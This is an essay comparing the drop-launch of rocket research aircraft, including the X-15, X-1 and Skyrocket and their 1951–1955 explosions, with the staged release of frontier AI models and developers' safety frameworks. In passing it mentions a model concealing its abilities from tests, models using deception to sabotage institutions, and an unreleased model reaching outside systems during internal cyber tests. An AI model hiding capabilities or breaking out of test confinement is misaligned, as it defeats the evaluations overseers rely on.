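# Drop-launch of rocket aircraft as a template for the staged release of high-capability AI

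## Drop-launch, staged release and what a template would have to carry over

In a drop-launch, a larger aircraft, the carrier, takes a small aircraft or rocket to altitude and releases it, and the smaller craft then flies on under its own power. American test crews flew rocket research aircraft this way from the 1940s on, mostly because a rocket engine empties its tanks in minutes and has no propellant to spare for the climb. Engineers also use a wider term, air-launch, which Kelly, Rogers and colleagues, in *Motivation for Air-Launch*, define as joining two or more air-vehicles that later separate in flight and that perform better together than the sum of their parts. That definition doesn't mention safety, but the practice also improved safety, because a crew that had carried a rocket aircraft up could inspect it in the air and bring it home if something was wrong.

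AI developers face a decision that looks similar. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, may be able to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Some developers therefore practise staged release, making a model available in steps, to more users or with more of its abilities each time. The likeness suggests a template in which a developer holds back dangerous abilities, checks them, and releases them only if the checks go well. Writers have compared AI with flight testing in general, but nobody seems to have published a developed argument for drop-launch in particular, so the comparison has to start from the two procedures themselves.

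### One flight of the X-15

The X-15 was a small rocket aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, each starting under the wing of a B-52 bomber from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Dennis Jenkins describes a flight day in the history of the program that NASA (2015) published. Preparation began weeks earlier, and a pilot spent 15 to 20 hours in a simulator for eight to ten minutes of flying, including sessions with simulated engine or instrument failures. The day before the flight, the ground crew hung the X-15 under the B-52's right wing and loaded propellants and gases by floodlight. The pilot climbed in wearing a pressure suit and worked through half an hour of checks before the crew closed the canopy. At the end of the runway, the crew pulled the safety pins from the release hooks, and the B-52 took off carrying the X-15.

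The captive phase, when the rocket aircraft is airborne but still attached to the carrier, lasted about an hour and a half. The B-52 first circled over Edwards up to 25,000 feet, so that the X-15 could still reach the dry lakebed below if it had to leave early, and then climbed to 45,000 feet on the way to the launch point. The B-52 supplied the X-15 with electricity and breathing oxygen and kept its liquid-oxygen tank full, while a chase pilot flew alongside and watched for leaks.

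Riding under the wing had its own risks. The mission rules provided for jettison, which could mean dumping propellant or dropping the rocket aircraft itself to remove a danger. If a fault on either aircraft threatened the B-52, its crew would drop the X-15 with the pilot inside, and he would have no flight controls until he started his power units from a small battery. Scott Crossfield, the first man to fly the X-15, called this simple mathematics: "Better to lose one man than four." According to NASA, the program never had to drop an X-15 for this reason.

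Twelve minutes before the drop the pilot started those power units and went through the prelaunch list. He moved the controls while the chase pilot watched the surfaces and reported how they responded. He tested the small jets that would steer the aircraft above the atmosphere. In the last minute he chilled the engine and set its igniter to idle. He then had 30 seconds to light the engine or shut it down before a lamp marked NO DROP came on, according to *X-15 pilot report, part 3*, a page on an enthusiast's website. NASA's 1964 booklet *Research at the Edge of Space* describes the final seconds of one flight. The B-52 pilot turned on a master arming switch, the countdown ran over the radio, and the X-15 pilot released his aircraft by throwing a switch in his own cockpit.

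Until release, the crews could still abort and bring the carrier and rocket aircraft back together. The X-15 program's flight numbers show that they did. Each number gives the aircraft, its count of free flights and the number of times a B-52 had carried it up, and the first free flight, on 8 June 1959, is numbered 1-1-5. The first of the four earlier trips was a planned captive flight. On the other three, according to the NASA booklet, the crew meant to drop the X-15 but a malfunction prevented it.

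After the drop, the X-15 pilot had about ten seconds to light the engine, enough for two attempts. If both failed, he glided down to the lakebed at the launch point. Planners laid every route over a chain of dry lakes. If the engine quit in the first 30 or 40 seconds, the pilot returned to the launch lake. If it ran for 70 seconds or more, he could usually reach Edwards. For shutdowns between those times, there were intermediate lakes. The program used its emergency sites ten times. On a normal flight, the engine burned for less than a minute and a half. The aircraft then coasted, came back down, dumped its leftover propellant near Edwards and landed as a glider at around 200 knots.

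### From training run to general release

An AI model goes through fewer fixed stages. First, in training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its behavior, until its answers become useful. Staff and outside testers then try to find out what it can do by giving it dangerous tasks under controlled conditions and by attacking its defenses (red-teaming). Next, the developer often uses the model for its own real work before releasing it, or without releasing it at all, which is called internal deployment.

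The captive phase is the apparent counterpart to internal deployment, but it fits badly because an X-15 under the wing had its engine off, while a model deployed internally is already running and may be writing the company's code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses internal use in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from 8 July. The company undertakes to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company could pose markedly greater risks than any model it has publicly analyzed, whether from pursuing aims of its own or from automating research. The public account may therefore come after the model has begun work.

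In some cases, the developer next gives outsiders limited access. Trusted access means giving vetted users model abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. In its October 2024 plans, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic proposed to vet such partners for their trustworthiness and the good their use would do.

At general release, anyone may use the model through an app or a programming interface, and safeguards limit access to its full abilities to keep people from using it for harm. The same 2024 plans describe several layers of safeguards. Classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognize dangerous content, check each request and the answer as it is generated. Slower monitoring covers the traffic afterwards, and staff repair the filters when someone finds a way around them, known as a jailbreak. All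 of this depends on the model staying on the developer's computers, where the developer can tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the model's trained parameters, known as open weights. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### The published rules for letting go

Most large developers have written down what they will require before a release. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have followed, and traces laws in California, New York and the European Union back to such documents. The core of the frameworks is an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger protections, those protections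 have to be in place.

Anthropic's 2026 policy has four thresholds. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. For such models, Anthropic promises classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft. The second threshold covers models that could replace the few world-class specialists needed for a novel weapon. The third covers systems with enough access and skill at deception to sabotage the institutions that rely on them. The fourth, on automated research, is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

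The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High cannot be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and one that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whatever the release plans. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, however, that version did not specify the responses to Critical. This gap began to matter in practice on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and began another version of the framework. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber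 tests, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The two companies differ a little in who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk assessment and on the release plans that depend on it. The board and a separate trust must also approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, the leadership decides after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on abilities and safeguards and, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

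*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, the lowest scored 8%, and the median was 18%. The wording on the decision to pause was sometimes non-binding, with phrases like "may consider", and it was often unclear who held a veto. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

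Their study also came before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, which loosened it on one point. The 2024 edition maintained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because if one developer paused by itself, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, for instance when it has a clear lead.

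### Five features to carry over

Drop-launch and staged release follow the same basic sequence of preparation, a period of holding, a check and a release. But for drop-launch to work as a template, staged release must also have the five features that made drop-launch protective.

1. **The dangerous phase happens away from people and ordinary work.** The X-15 lit its engine high over desert, after it had fallen clear of the B-52. The separation was never total, since the third X-15 blew up during an engine run on the ground in June 1960, though nobody was seriously hurt. The equivalent for a model would be that its dangerous abilities come into play only in sealed test systems until release.

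2. **A check just before release measures the danger.** The X-15 pilot tried out the controls and readied the engine that he was about to depend on, minutes before he depended on them. A developer would have to test for the harmful ability itself, in the version about to go out. Stelling and colleagues point to a difficulty with no counterpart in a fuel gauge, which is that a capable model might conceal what it can do.

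3. **Refusing release leaves the system safe.** A B-52 could land with the X-15 still on its hooks. A withheld model would have to be similarly inert, which means that nobody steals it, that it does no damage in internal use, and that holding it back does not simply hand the field to a less careful developer.

4. **Named people can stop the release.** The B-52 pilot had his arming switch and the X-15 pilot his launch switch, and both men knew which was whose.

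5. **A failure after release stays small.** Ordinarily the worst outcome for an X-15 that had dropped away cleanly was the loss of one aircraft and one pilot. For a model this would take a limit on how many people a failure can reach, or a way of taking the model back in time.

A developer could adopt some of these features without the others. It could give a named officer a real veto but have no test good enough to base the veto on. Even a good test is less useful if the developer has already been using the model internally for months before running it.

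### What flight testing can and cannot lend to AI

The best-known tool of flight testing is envelope expansion, which Michael O'Connor, a Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, recommends to AI developers in *The Right Stuff for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2023). An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which it can fly safely. Testers begin in the middle, where they trust their predictions most, perhaps with a single circuit of the airfield, and move outward a step at a time. The X-15 program did the same. It started with an unpowered glide, flew for many months on smaller interim engines, and took 45 flights to reach Mach 6, six times the speed of sound. Planners had expected about 17 flights to be enough to reach the design speed and altitude.

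O'Connor acknowledges limits to his comparison. An AI system's envelope has far more dimensions than an aircraft's, and it may change if the system keeps learning. The same input can produce different outputs for reasons nobody can see. Software firms also tolerate more risk than flight testers, because they can fix a program quickly and software failures have rarely killed anyone.

He leaves out the carrier. Envelope expansion is advice about the order in which to try things. It works just as well for an aircraft that takes off from a runway, and it does not involve a particular moment when someone lets the aircraft go. It does not settle who may refuse a release, or what state the system is in after a refusal. It also does not address a feature peculiar to AI, which is that millions of users go on exploring the envelope after a general release, in whatever order they please.

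A comparison like either of these supports a conclusion only if the similarities include whatever caused the outcome. If drop-launch kept people safe, that is evidence that staged release will too only if the two share the features that made drop-launch safe. An abort was safe because the hooks under the B-52's wing could hold the X-15 all the way back to the runway. If nothing serves the same function when a developer withholds a model, calling that decision an abort adds no evidence that it is safe.

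Factors other than drop-launch may also explain the X-15's safety record. Jenkins, in the NASA history, credits the record in part to contingency planning and thinks simulator training played a major role. He also describes an airframe strong enough to take a great deal of punishment. Few of these factors depend on a carrier aircraft. Someone who copied the drop-launch but skipped the simulator training would have little reason to expect the X-15's results.

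One of those causes, learning from accidents, may not be available to AI. In November 1959 an engine explosion forced Crossfield down, and the second X-15's fuselage broke on landing. The aircraft was flying again about three months later, and the program had learned from the accident. Stelling and colleagues argue that older industries built up their safety practices this way, but that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global in scale, which would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

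## The Bell X-1 and Douglas Skyrocket: why rocket aircraft were carried aloft

Two early American cases suggest that engineers launched rocket aircraft from bombers only partly for the safety of igniting them in empty sky rather than on a runway. Their motive matters because, if it was safety, drop-launch is a precedent for asking AI developers to give something up for the sake of caution. Bell Aircraft's X-1, which in October 1947 became the first piloted aircraft to break the sound barrier in level flight, was carried aloft mainly because its tanks had become too small for any other kind of launch. Douglas designed the Skyrocket, which in 1953 became the first aircraft to fly at twice the speed of sound, to take off from a runway, and converted it to air launch after the ground take-offs proved disappointing and dangerous.

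### The argument over the X-1

The Army Air Forces paid for the X-1, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, advised on the design. Ezra Kotcher, the Army engineer who ran the project, was considering using a second aircraft to help before he had found a builder. In a memo he drafted in March 1944, quoted in *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight* (Young, 1997), Kotcher wrote that if a rocket motor used too much fuel for a small airplane, it might be feasible to tow the airplane to altitude and avoid "the enormous fuel requirements" of accelerating and climbing, but he gave no safety reason for the tow.

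The NACA's safety concern was the rocket itself. Its chief test pilot at the Langley laboratory in Virginia swore that none of his pilots would fly an aircraft powered by "a damned firecracker". Yet the NACA wanted the X-1 to take off from the ground, and in December 1944 it objected strongly to a rival design from McDonnell Aircraft that needed a carrier aircraft. Its official reason was that ground take-offs would give data on a wider range of ordinary flying. Young thinks another motive mattered as much. Langley was a busy airfield next to heavily populated areas, so nobody could expect to air-launch a rocket aircraft there. Air launch would move the tests somewhere remote, and the NACA's managers might lose control of them. The NACA was the most cautious organization in the project, but the option it favored might have kept the rocket close to a town.

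Bell's own people disagreed too. Robert Woods, the company's co-founder and chief engineer, hoped to develop the X-1 into an interceptor, a fighter that climbs fast from its base to meet incoming bombers, so it would have to take off without a carrier. According to the San Diego Air and Space Museum, the design engineer Benson Hamlin favored a carrier because the rocket would then burn propellant only for the short climb from launch height to the test altitude of 35,000 feet. He even wanted skids in place of wheels. Young reports that Hamlin and Robert Stanley, who led the design team, argued that a carrier would be safer as well as save propellant. According to the museum, the company's president, Lawrence Bell, eventually compromised by giving Woods retractable wheels and Stanley a carrier.

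### The late turbopump

A technical failure probably did more than the president's ruling to settle how the X-1 would be launched. The aircraft's engine burned alcohol with liquid oxygen in four chambers, each giving 1,500 pounds of thrust. In the original design, a turbopump (a turbine-driven pump) forced both liquids into the chambers against the pressure of the burning gas, so the tanks could be light aluminum cylinders.

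But the pump fell far behind schedule. Stanley insisted, over the NACA's objections, on using high-pressure nitrogen to push the propellants out of the tanks instead. The tanks then had to withstand 350 pounds per square inch, so Bell made them of heavy steel and nearly spherical, which wasted room in a tubular fuselage. Bell also added twelve containers of nitrogen at 4,500 pounds per square inch. Landing weight rose by a ton. The propellant load fell from 8,160 pounds to an estimated 4,680, and the engine's burn time from 4.2 minutes to 2.5.

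Boslaugh, in *The X-1 Project*, gives the original burn time as five minutes. Young's figure of 4.2 minutes fits the propellant loads better, because both versions then burn about 1,900 pounds a minute, as the same engine should. The two historians agree that Bell had to use air launch as a result.

Launching from the air shortened the climb that the rocket had to power. The Army and the NACA had specified at least two minutes of full power at 35,000 feet, and Bell expected a rocket-powered design to climb at more than 20,000 feet a minute. By a rough calculation, the climb from sea level would take up to 35,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.75 minutes. A drop at 25,000 feet, the height Bell chose, left 10,000 feet to climb, which would take up to half a minute.

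| | Pump-fed, from the ground | Nitrogen-fed, from the ground | Nitrogen-fed, dropped at 25,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propellant | 8,160 lb | 4,680 lb | 4,680 lb |
| Burn time | 4.2 min | 2.5 min | 2.5 min |
| Climb to 35,000 feet | 1.75 min | 1.75 min | 0.5 min |
| Full power left for the test | about 2.5 min | about 0.75 min | about 2 min |

These calculations are rough because they assume full thrust throughout the climb and ignore the take-off run and the aircraft's changing weight. The aircraft Bell could build would have had less than half the test time its customers wanted if it took off from the ground, but launching it from a B-29 bomber gave it roughly all of that time.

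The Air Force Flight Test Center's *January 5, 1949* describes the X-1's only ground take-off, flown by Chuck Yeager, who had broken the sound barrier. The landing gear was too fragile for full tanks, so he carried half the usual propellant, enough for about 100 seconds of power according to White Eagle Aerospace. He climbed almost vertically to 23,000 feet and circled until the fuel ran out. On an ordinary flight, a B-29 would have released him at about that height with full tanks.

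### The Skyrocket's ground take-offs

Douglas designed the Skyrocket for the Navy with a jet engine for take-off and climb and a rocket for high-speed flight. Nobody yet wanted to air-launch it, as the historian Richard Hallion recounts in Hunley's *Toward Mach 2* (1999), the record of a NASA symposium. The first flights, from February 1948, used only the jet, which was so weak that the aircraft needed a very long take-off run even with four small solid rockets strapped on.

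In January 1949 Douglas began flying a Skyrocket with both jet and rocket engines. With both at full thrust it took off in less than half a mile, and in June it passed the speed of sound. Even so, Boslaugh, in *The D-558-II Project*, calls the results disappointing. Its top speed before the rocket propellant ran out was only a little over Mach 1, less than Douglas had designed it to reach. The take-offs were also alarming, since the pilot was travelling down the runway at 150 miles an hour with a load of rocket propellant behind him, and an accident could have caused what Boslaugh calls "a monstrous explosion".

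Later in 1949 Hugh Dryden, the NACA's director of research, recommended that the Navy convert the Skyrocket to air launch. According to Hallion, Dryden wanted to make flights safer, improve the aircraft's performance and let engineers compare its swept wing with the X-1's straight one over the same range of speeds. The Navy agreed that autumn.

Douglas converted two of the three aircraft first, in different ways, so comparing them shows where the extra speed came from. The third Skyrocket kept its jet. It carried 362 gallons of rocket propellant and 260 gallons of jet fuel, and weighed 15,266 pounds at launch. Douglas replaced the second aircraft's jet with more propellant tanks. That aircraft carried 723 gallons of rocket propellant and weighed 15,787 pounds, so it had twice the propellant for an engine of the same rated thrust, at about 3% more weight. The carrier made this exchange worthwhile,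 because an all-rocket Skyrocket launched from the ground would have used much of the extra propellant to take off and climb.

The all-rocket Skyrocket reached Mach 1.88 in August 1951. On 20 November 1953 Scott Crossfield, later the X-15's first pilot, flew it to Mach 2.005, or 1,291 miles an hour. The 1951 speed is a better measure of what air launch contributed, because by 1953 the crew had improved the aircraft in other ways. Extended nozzles and higher tank pressures had raised the thrust from 6,000 pounds to nearly 9,000. Mechanics chilled the alcohol overnight to fit in another 10 to 15 gallons, taped every crack and polished the skin.

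### How much of it was safety

Engineers therefore drop-launched the Skyrocket partly to keep danger away from the ground, but they drop-launched the X-1 mostly for other reasons. The wider history of air launch is consistent with this. In their 2017 review of motives for air launch, Kelly and colleagues write that it has let researchers simplify experimental aircraft, improve their performance and focus each flight on what they wanted to test. For the X-1, they cite the high test altitude and the short burn time. They also describe a German precedent from the Second World War, the rocket-powered Messerschmitt Me 163A. It could reach 570 miles an hour after taking off from the ground, but one reached 624 after being towed to altitude, which saved the propellant needed for the climb.

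The same review covers the Ohka, a Japanese suicide aircraft that bombers dropped within reach of its target. Air launch allowed its designers to leave out everything it did not need to fly and explode. So any protection from air launch has to come from how the crews use it, not from the release itself.

Air launch gave the pilots of the X-1 and the Skyrocket some protection. They no longer had to take off from a runway with full tanks, and they began each flight with thousands of feet of altitude in which to deal with trouble. But ground crews still faced the danger of filling those tanks. On the morning of the Mach 2 flight, ice blocked a vent on the Skyrocket, and hydrogen peroxide, which powered its propellant pump, sprayed over a mechanic named Jack Moise. A colleague who hosed him down was then found to have peroxide burns on his own legs. Two years earlier, an explosion on the ground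 had destroyed the third X-1. Air launch also put the bomber crew in danger, because they had to fly for an hour or so with a loaded rocket aircraft attached.

Crossfield's account in Hunley also describes a small change that put speed ahead of caution. Two pipes stuck out of the Skyrocket's tail to keep any propellant it dumped clear of the B-29. They caused drag, so for the Mach 2 attempt a rocket mechanic, Jack Russell, made aluminum ones that curved into the engine's wake and burned off after ignition. The pipes were needed to protect the B-29 only until the Skyrocket dropped away. Crossfield did not mention how well the curved ones would have kept propellant clear of the B-29 if he had needed to dump it while still attached.

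### What the carrier paid and what withholding costs

A practice can protect people even if its inventors had other aims, but their motive affects whether anyone will stick to it when in a hurry. An engineer who skipped the carrier to save time would have lost the speed that the program existed to reach. Crossfield called air launch "a poor man's first stage", and rocket engineers would use a first stage even if no safety rule required it. Woods and the NACA had their own reasons to resist air launch, but they had no workable alternative after the tanks shrank.

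Launching from a B-29 made the rocket airplane faster, but holding back an AI model does not in itself make the model more capable. The developer has already paid for the training, and each additional month of checking costs it fees from customers it could be serving, some of whom may sign up with a competitor. A company that cuts the holding period short may well make more money. Anthropic's stated reason for not promising to pause alone, that developers with weaker protections would then set the pace, reflects the same competitive pressure.

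It would be a mistake to make the flight programs sound free of such pressures. The carrier paid for itself on every successful flight, but an abort paid nothing and used up a day's work. Bell was also a contractor, and to Stanley time was money. Before the X-1's second captive flight, in January 1946, he gave the NACA's technicians until half past two that afternoon to finish installing their instruments, and made it clear that the flight would leave with or without them. (Those instruments were for research, so he was prepared to lose data by it, which is not the same as taking a risk with the pilot.)

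Rivalry with the Navy may have contributed to the X-1's only take-off from the ground. *Beyond Mach 1*, a chapter on the engineering-history site ETHW, attributes Yeager's flight to the Air Force's interest in an interceptor, and perhaps also to a rumor that the Navy was about to launch a Skyrocket from the ground under rocket power. White Eagle Aerospace is more confident that the Air Force timed the flight to get in first. The X-1 carried only half a load of propellant, and repeating the flight would have gained the Air Force very little, whereas an AI developer can gain customers each time it releases a model early.

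A developer can still benefit from a model while holding it back from the public. It can give a few chosen organizations access, charge them, and build partnerships that last beyond the trial. Those partners will use the model for real work and find faults that the developer's own testers missed, while a fault affects a dozen customers rather than millions. A record of careful releases might also win the trust of governments and of buyers with a lot to lose, such as hospitals and banks.

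On the first captive flight, Bell measured the pressures on the X-1's wing to find out whether the aircraft would separate cleanly from the B-29. It then tested the X-1's handling in ten glides without an engine. Bell needed this information anyway, and collecting it in stages was the cheapest way to get it without losing the aircraft.

The reply is good but incomplete. It probably means that some period of limited access is in a developer's own interest. But partners find the obvious faults early, so a fifth month of restricted access is likely to turn up less than the first did, while lost sales continue at the same rate or faster. Trust increases sales only if buyers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. The X-1 needed its carrier as much on its last rocket flight as on its first, whereas a developer's commercial reasons for restricting a model can run out after a few months,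 whether or not the safeguards are ready.

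## Accidents while attached to the carrier or leaving it, 1951–1966

Between August 1951 and August 1955, four of Bell's rocket aircraft exploded before their carriers released them, although none had its engine running. The explosions killed two men, badly burned two more and wrecked two bombers. In 1955 investigators found that all four aircraft had the same fault in the leather gaskets that sealed their oxygen systems.

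### Two losses in 1951

The X-1D was a second-generation X-1, for which Bell finally had its turbopump. Nitrogen still worked the flaps and landing gear and pushed propellant out of the tanks when the crew needed to dump it. The Air Force hoped the X-1D would reach Mach 2 before the Navy's Skyrocket did. The aircraft had made one glide flight when the Air Force advised its pilot, Frank Everest, to "see what it could do wide open", according to Richard Hallion's history of the Edwards research station, which NASA (2023) has put online.

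According to The X-Hunters' *In-flight Explosion*, Everest entered the X-1D's cockpit on 22 August 1951 as its B-50 carrier climbed through 7,000 feet, and saw that the nitrogen pressure was very low. He and the Bell engineers on board decided to abort and dump the propellants. Boslaugh's *The Second Generation X-1s* reports that Everest opened a valve to pressurize the liquid-oxygen tank, closed it briefly to check the pressure, and opened it again. Something exploded inside the X-1D, and a chase pilot reported smoke and flames. Everest scrambled back into the bomber, and the flight engineer, Jack Ridley, pulled the release handle. The X-1D hit the desert less than a minute later, and no one was hurt.

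According to NASA's *Second Generation X-1*, the accident board theorized that leaking alcohol had mixed with air and that a spark from the X-1D's radio or an external power source had ignited it. The explosion came just as Everest opened the oxygen valve, but the board apparently discounted the timing. Boslaugh suggests that it did so because liquid oxygen cannot explode without fuel. Alcohol was the obvious fuel on board.

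On 9 November a B-50 took up the X-1-3, the third of the original X-1s, for a captive flight, without a drop, to test its system for dumping propellant. The X-1-3 lost nitrogen pressure and its pilot, Joe Cannon, could not dump the propellant, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 153804*. The bomber landed with the X-1-3 still attached and loaded. The crew parked away from other aircraft and restored the nitrogen pressure. When Cannon began to pressurize the oxygen tank, the X-1-3 exploded. He jumped out but suffered bad burns before anyone could pull him clear, and the fire destroyed both aircraft.

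The X-1-3 was lost on the ground, after the carrier had landed with it still attached. NASA's *X-1 Being Mated to the EB-50A* also places the fire during defueling after a captive flight. The landing went well, as it would have after an ordinary abort. But the aircraft stayed dangerous until its tanks were empty, and to empty them the crew had to pressurize the oxygen tank, as they would before a launch. Everest had also been pressurizing the tank because he had decided not to fly, so both of the 1951 explosions came while the crew was trying to make the aircraft safe.

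Investigators had a different explanation for the X-1-3 accident. They thought the bundle of high-pressure tubes that stored the aircraft's nitrogen might have fractured. Searchers found pieces of tubing as far as 75 meters away, and similar bundles tended to fracture when engineers at Edwards jolted them. The tubes also sat next to the oxygen tank, where the cold could have made the metal brittle. In response to the finding, Bell replaced the tube bundle in another aircraft, the X-1A, with spherical tanks.

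### Lake Ontario, 1953

The X-2 was Bell's next rocket aircraft, with swept wings and a planned speed above Mach 3. On 12 May 1953 a B-50 carried the second X-2 over Lake Ontario at 30,000 feet, again with no plan to drop it. Liquid oxygen boils away steadily, so the bomber had equipment to keep the X-2's tank full. This Day in Aviation's *12 May 1953* reports that the X-2 exploded during a test of that equipment, while Jean "Skip" Ziegler, Bell's chief of flight research, was in the bomb bay above it.

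The blast killed Ziegler and Frank Wolko, an engineer on the bomber. Robert Walters, a technician, suffered bad burns and an eye injury. The bomber's pilots, William Leyshon and David Howe, landed at Bell's factory airfield. According to the Aviation Safety Network, inspectors later found a crack in the wing's main spar, and the bomber never flew again.

The X-2 fell into the lake, and searchers recovered almost none of it. Bell built another X-2 fuselage, with an engine and tanks, to look for the cause. Boslaugh writes that the board blamed leaking alcohol and an electrical spark, the same cause given for the X-1D. According to a NASA photo caption, however, nobody could determine a cause from so little debris. Both accounts could be right, since the board described its finding only as probable.

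### One minute before the drop

The X-1A exploded on 8 August 1955, on what would have been its 26th flight and its second for the NACA. Stanley Butchart, who was flying the B-29, described the accident in an interview published in *The Spoken Word* (Peebles, 2003). The flight was routine until one minute before the drop. The X-1A's pilot, Joe Walker, then flipped the switch to pressurize the tanks, as crews had done for years, and the bomber lurched so hard that Butchart thought he had hit another aircraft.

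The X-1A's oxygen tank had burst, and debris cracked the canopy of a chase plane. Walker, stunned and without an oxygen supply, got out of the cockpit at around 31,000 feet. Butchart gave him a few breaths from his own mask until the crew found a spare hose.

The X-1A was still attached, with its oxygen draining away and a full tank of alcohol. Dick Payne, the crew chief, climbed into the damaged cockpit to dump the fuel, but very little came out. The explosion had also knocked down the X-1A's landing gear, which now hung underneath and could not be retracted in flight. Butchart still wanted to land because he thought the gear would fold if he touched down gently. He flew near the base for more than half an hour while people on the ground, including Scott Crossfield, offered advice. Finally Joe Vensel, Butchart's superior, told him, "you might as well drop it. Pick a good place."

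Dropping the X-1A was also risky. With the oxygen gone from the front and the alcohol still in the back, it was badly tail-heavy, and its nose might swing up into the bomber. Boslaugh reports that Butchart made the hardest left turn the B-29 could manage, to throw the X-1A clear as he released it. The rocket plane pitched up so sharply that it nearly looped, then fell onto the Edwards bombing range and started a small brush fire. According to NASA's biography of Butchart, the B-29 landed undamaged, with nobody hurt.

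### The residue in the oxygen tank

The investigators had more evidence this time. A chase pilot had seen liquid oxygen draining out of the X-1A, and the wreckage was on dry land. The X-1B, a near twin of the lost aircraft, had returned to Edwards a week earlier. The investigators laid the debris out on a hangar floor and parked the X-1B beside it.

Investigators soon ruled out the older explanations. The spherical nitrogen tanks Bell had fitted because of the X-1-3 had survived the crash, so they could not have exploded. The pressure regulators were in good condition, so it was unlikely that anyone had overfilled the oxygen tank with gas. The oxygen tank had burst from within, but it was not supposed to contain anything that could burn.

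The investigators found about a tablespoon of brown, oily liquid at the bottom of the X-1B's oxygen tank. When one of them asked what it was, a Bell representative answered, "We have that all the time. We just wipe it out." Donald Bellman, a NACA engineer, collected the liquid in small bottles and sent samples to two laboratories. A well-regarded laboratory in Los Angeles told him little more than that it was a hydrocarbon and should not be near liquid oxygen. The Air Force's chemists at Edwards identified it as tricresyl phosphate, or TCP, a substance used to treat leather.

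Bellman later told Boslaugh about a cruder test in which he and a colleague put a drop of the liquid on a bench, poured a little liquid oxygen over it and hit it with a hammer. It made a crack like a rifle shot. Bellman then had a test stand built to drop a five-pound weight ten feet onto gasket leather soaked in liquid oxygen, and onto frozen drops of TCP. All 30 tests produced explosions.

From these results, the board could work out what had probably happened in the X-1A:

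1. Bell sealed the joints of the oxygen system with gaskets of Ulmer leather, which its makers had impregnated with equal parts of TCP and carnauba wax. One gasket sat under the bolted cover of an inspection hole in the oxygen tank.
2. The bolts squeezed the leather. Experiments showed that if a compressed gasket stood overnight at room temperature, the TCP separated from the leather and wax and ran out into crevices and the bottom of the tank.
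3. When the ground crew filled the tank, the TCP froze. Fuel and oxygen were now in direct contact, and a small shock could detonate them.
4. Walker's switch opened the pressurizing valve. The pressure hit the tank suddenly, and the jolt was enough to set off the mixture.

This does not explain why the aircraft hadn't all blown up long before. Butchart said he didn't know why nothing had happened the other few hundred times that crews pressurized a tank. Bellman's tests established that the mixture would explode if struck, but they could not show how often a pressure wave would strike hard enough, or how much TCP a given tank held on a given day. Bell's habit of wiping out the residue may have prevented some explosions, but it also removed the evidence.

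### Why the earlier inquiries missed it

Sources disagree about how confidently the gaskets can be blamed for the three earlier explosions. NASA's account of the second-generation X-1s attributes all four to TCP. Hallion, in the NASA history, reports the more cautious conclusion that the gaskets destroyed the X-1A and could have caused the others. He thinks the original investigators may have been right about the X-1-3, because the nitrogen tubes fractured so readily. Its crew had just restored the nitrogen pressure and was starting to pressurize the oxygen tank, which fits either fault. Investigators had no wreckage from the X-2 to examine.

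The best evidence that the gaskets were the main problem came afterwards. Mechanics removed them from the surviving Bell aircraft, and no more of those aircraft exploded. (Other rocket aircraft still could. In the X-15's explosion on the ground in June 1960, the ammonia tank seems to have gone first, according to notes in the *X-15-3 #672 Accident Report* (1960).)

The earlier boards treated the accidents as separate problems, and NASA writes that they found no common factor. They were not obviously careless. Each had a plausible cause to consider, and for the X-2 nearly all the other evidence was lost in the lake. One clue was that two aircraft, in August and November 1951, had exploded as their pilots pressurized the oxygen tank. Anyone who had compared the two accounts might have opened an oxygen tank four years earlier, although an investigator who knew that liquid oxygen doesn't explode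 on its own would have had some reason to look elsewhere.

The failure to use what people outside the inquiries already knew is harder to excuse. Experts in the bottled-gas trade told Bellman that Ulmer leather could explode from a fairly light impact at high pressure and low temperature. Gas companies had learned this from laboratory tests as early as 1950 or 1951, around the time of the first accident. Bell's staff knew that an oily liquid kept appearing in the tanks, but nobody before Bellman connected it with the gas companies' finding.

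Meanwhile, Bell kept building and flying aircraft with the same gaskets. Ziegler and Wolko died a year and a half after the X-1-3 burned. The X-1A completed about 19 flights with its new nitrogen tanks before it exploded, and anyone judging by those flights would have thought the repair had worked.

### When dropping the aircraft helped

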